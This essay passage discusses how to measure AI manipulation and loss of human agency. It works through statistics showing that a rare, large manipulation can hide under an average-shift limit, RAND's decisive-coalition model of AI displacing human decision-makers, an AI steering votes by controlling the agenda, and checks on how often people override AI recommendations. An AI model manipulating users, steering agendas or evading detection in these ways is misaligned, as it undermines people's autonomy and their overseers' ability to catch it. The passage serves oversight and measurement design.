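The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to make its safety thresholds measurable. For manipulation, a number would help only if it captured the right feature of the results. Suppose ratings also drift at random with a standard deviation of 22 points, the spread of the shifts in Shen and colleagues' data, and follow a bell curve. Ignoring the ends of the scale, the number of people in a group of 1,000 who move at least 50 points towards the AI's goal would be:

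| AI policy | Average shift | People who move 50 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 12 |
| Moves everyone by 9.75 points | 9.75 | 34 |
| Moves 95% by 5 points and 5% by 100 | 9.75 | 69 |

The bottom two policies get the same result under a limit on the average shift, but an ordinary sample is enough to tell them apart if the test instead limits the number of very large shifts, compared with a control group. An AI that affects one user in a thousand would be much harder to catch, and no sample size will help if the recruiters exclude the people it affects.

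### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) examine who has the authority to decide, rather than how far an AI moves each person. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to count "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle an outcome if they agree. They track how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them.

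In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten smallest decisive coalitions, all human. If AI systems replace two members, there are still ten, but only one is entirely human. If they replace a third member, no all-human coalition remains, and the three AIs can decide every vote by themselves. These counts don't depend on any assumption about rationality, because they follow from the voting rule and the list of members. In Moon and Boudreaux's end state, a single smallest coalition decides every question.

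The assumed human model also matters for agenda control, where an AI chooses which options people see. Suppose three people vote on plans A, B and C, and rank them A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. An AI that wants A schedules B against C first, with the winner facing A. If people vote for the plan they prefer at each step, B wins the first vote and then loses to A.

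People who think one step ahead know that A would beat B in the final but lose to C. The two who prefer C to A therefore vote for C in the first round, and C wins. The same agenda always produces A when people don't think ahead and never does when they do, though any two people form a decisive coalition in both cases. The AI's power is also the same in both, because it can still get A against voters who think ahead by putting B last instead. Predicting what a particular agenda will do therefore requires knowing how people reason.

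Advice raises a similar problem, because a committee of five people who always follow an AI's recommendation counts as fully human. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is. Override rates need careful interpretation. If an AI is right 98 per cent of the time, someone who checks every recommendation perfectly overrides 2 per cent of them, and someone who checks none overrides none. Inserting a few deliberately wrong recommendations would distinguish the two much faster, because only the careful person would reject them.
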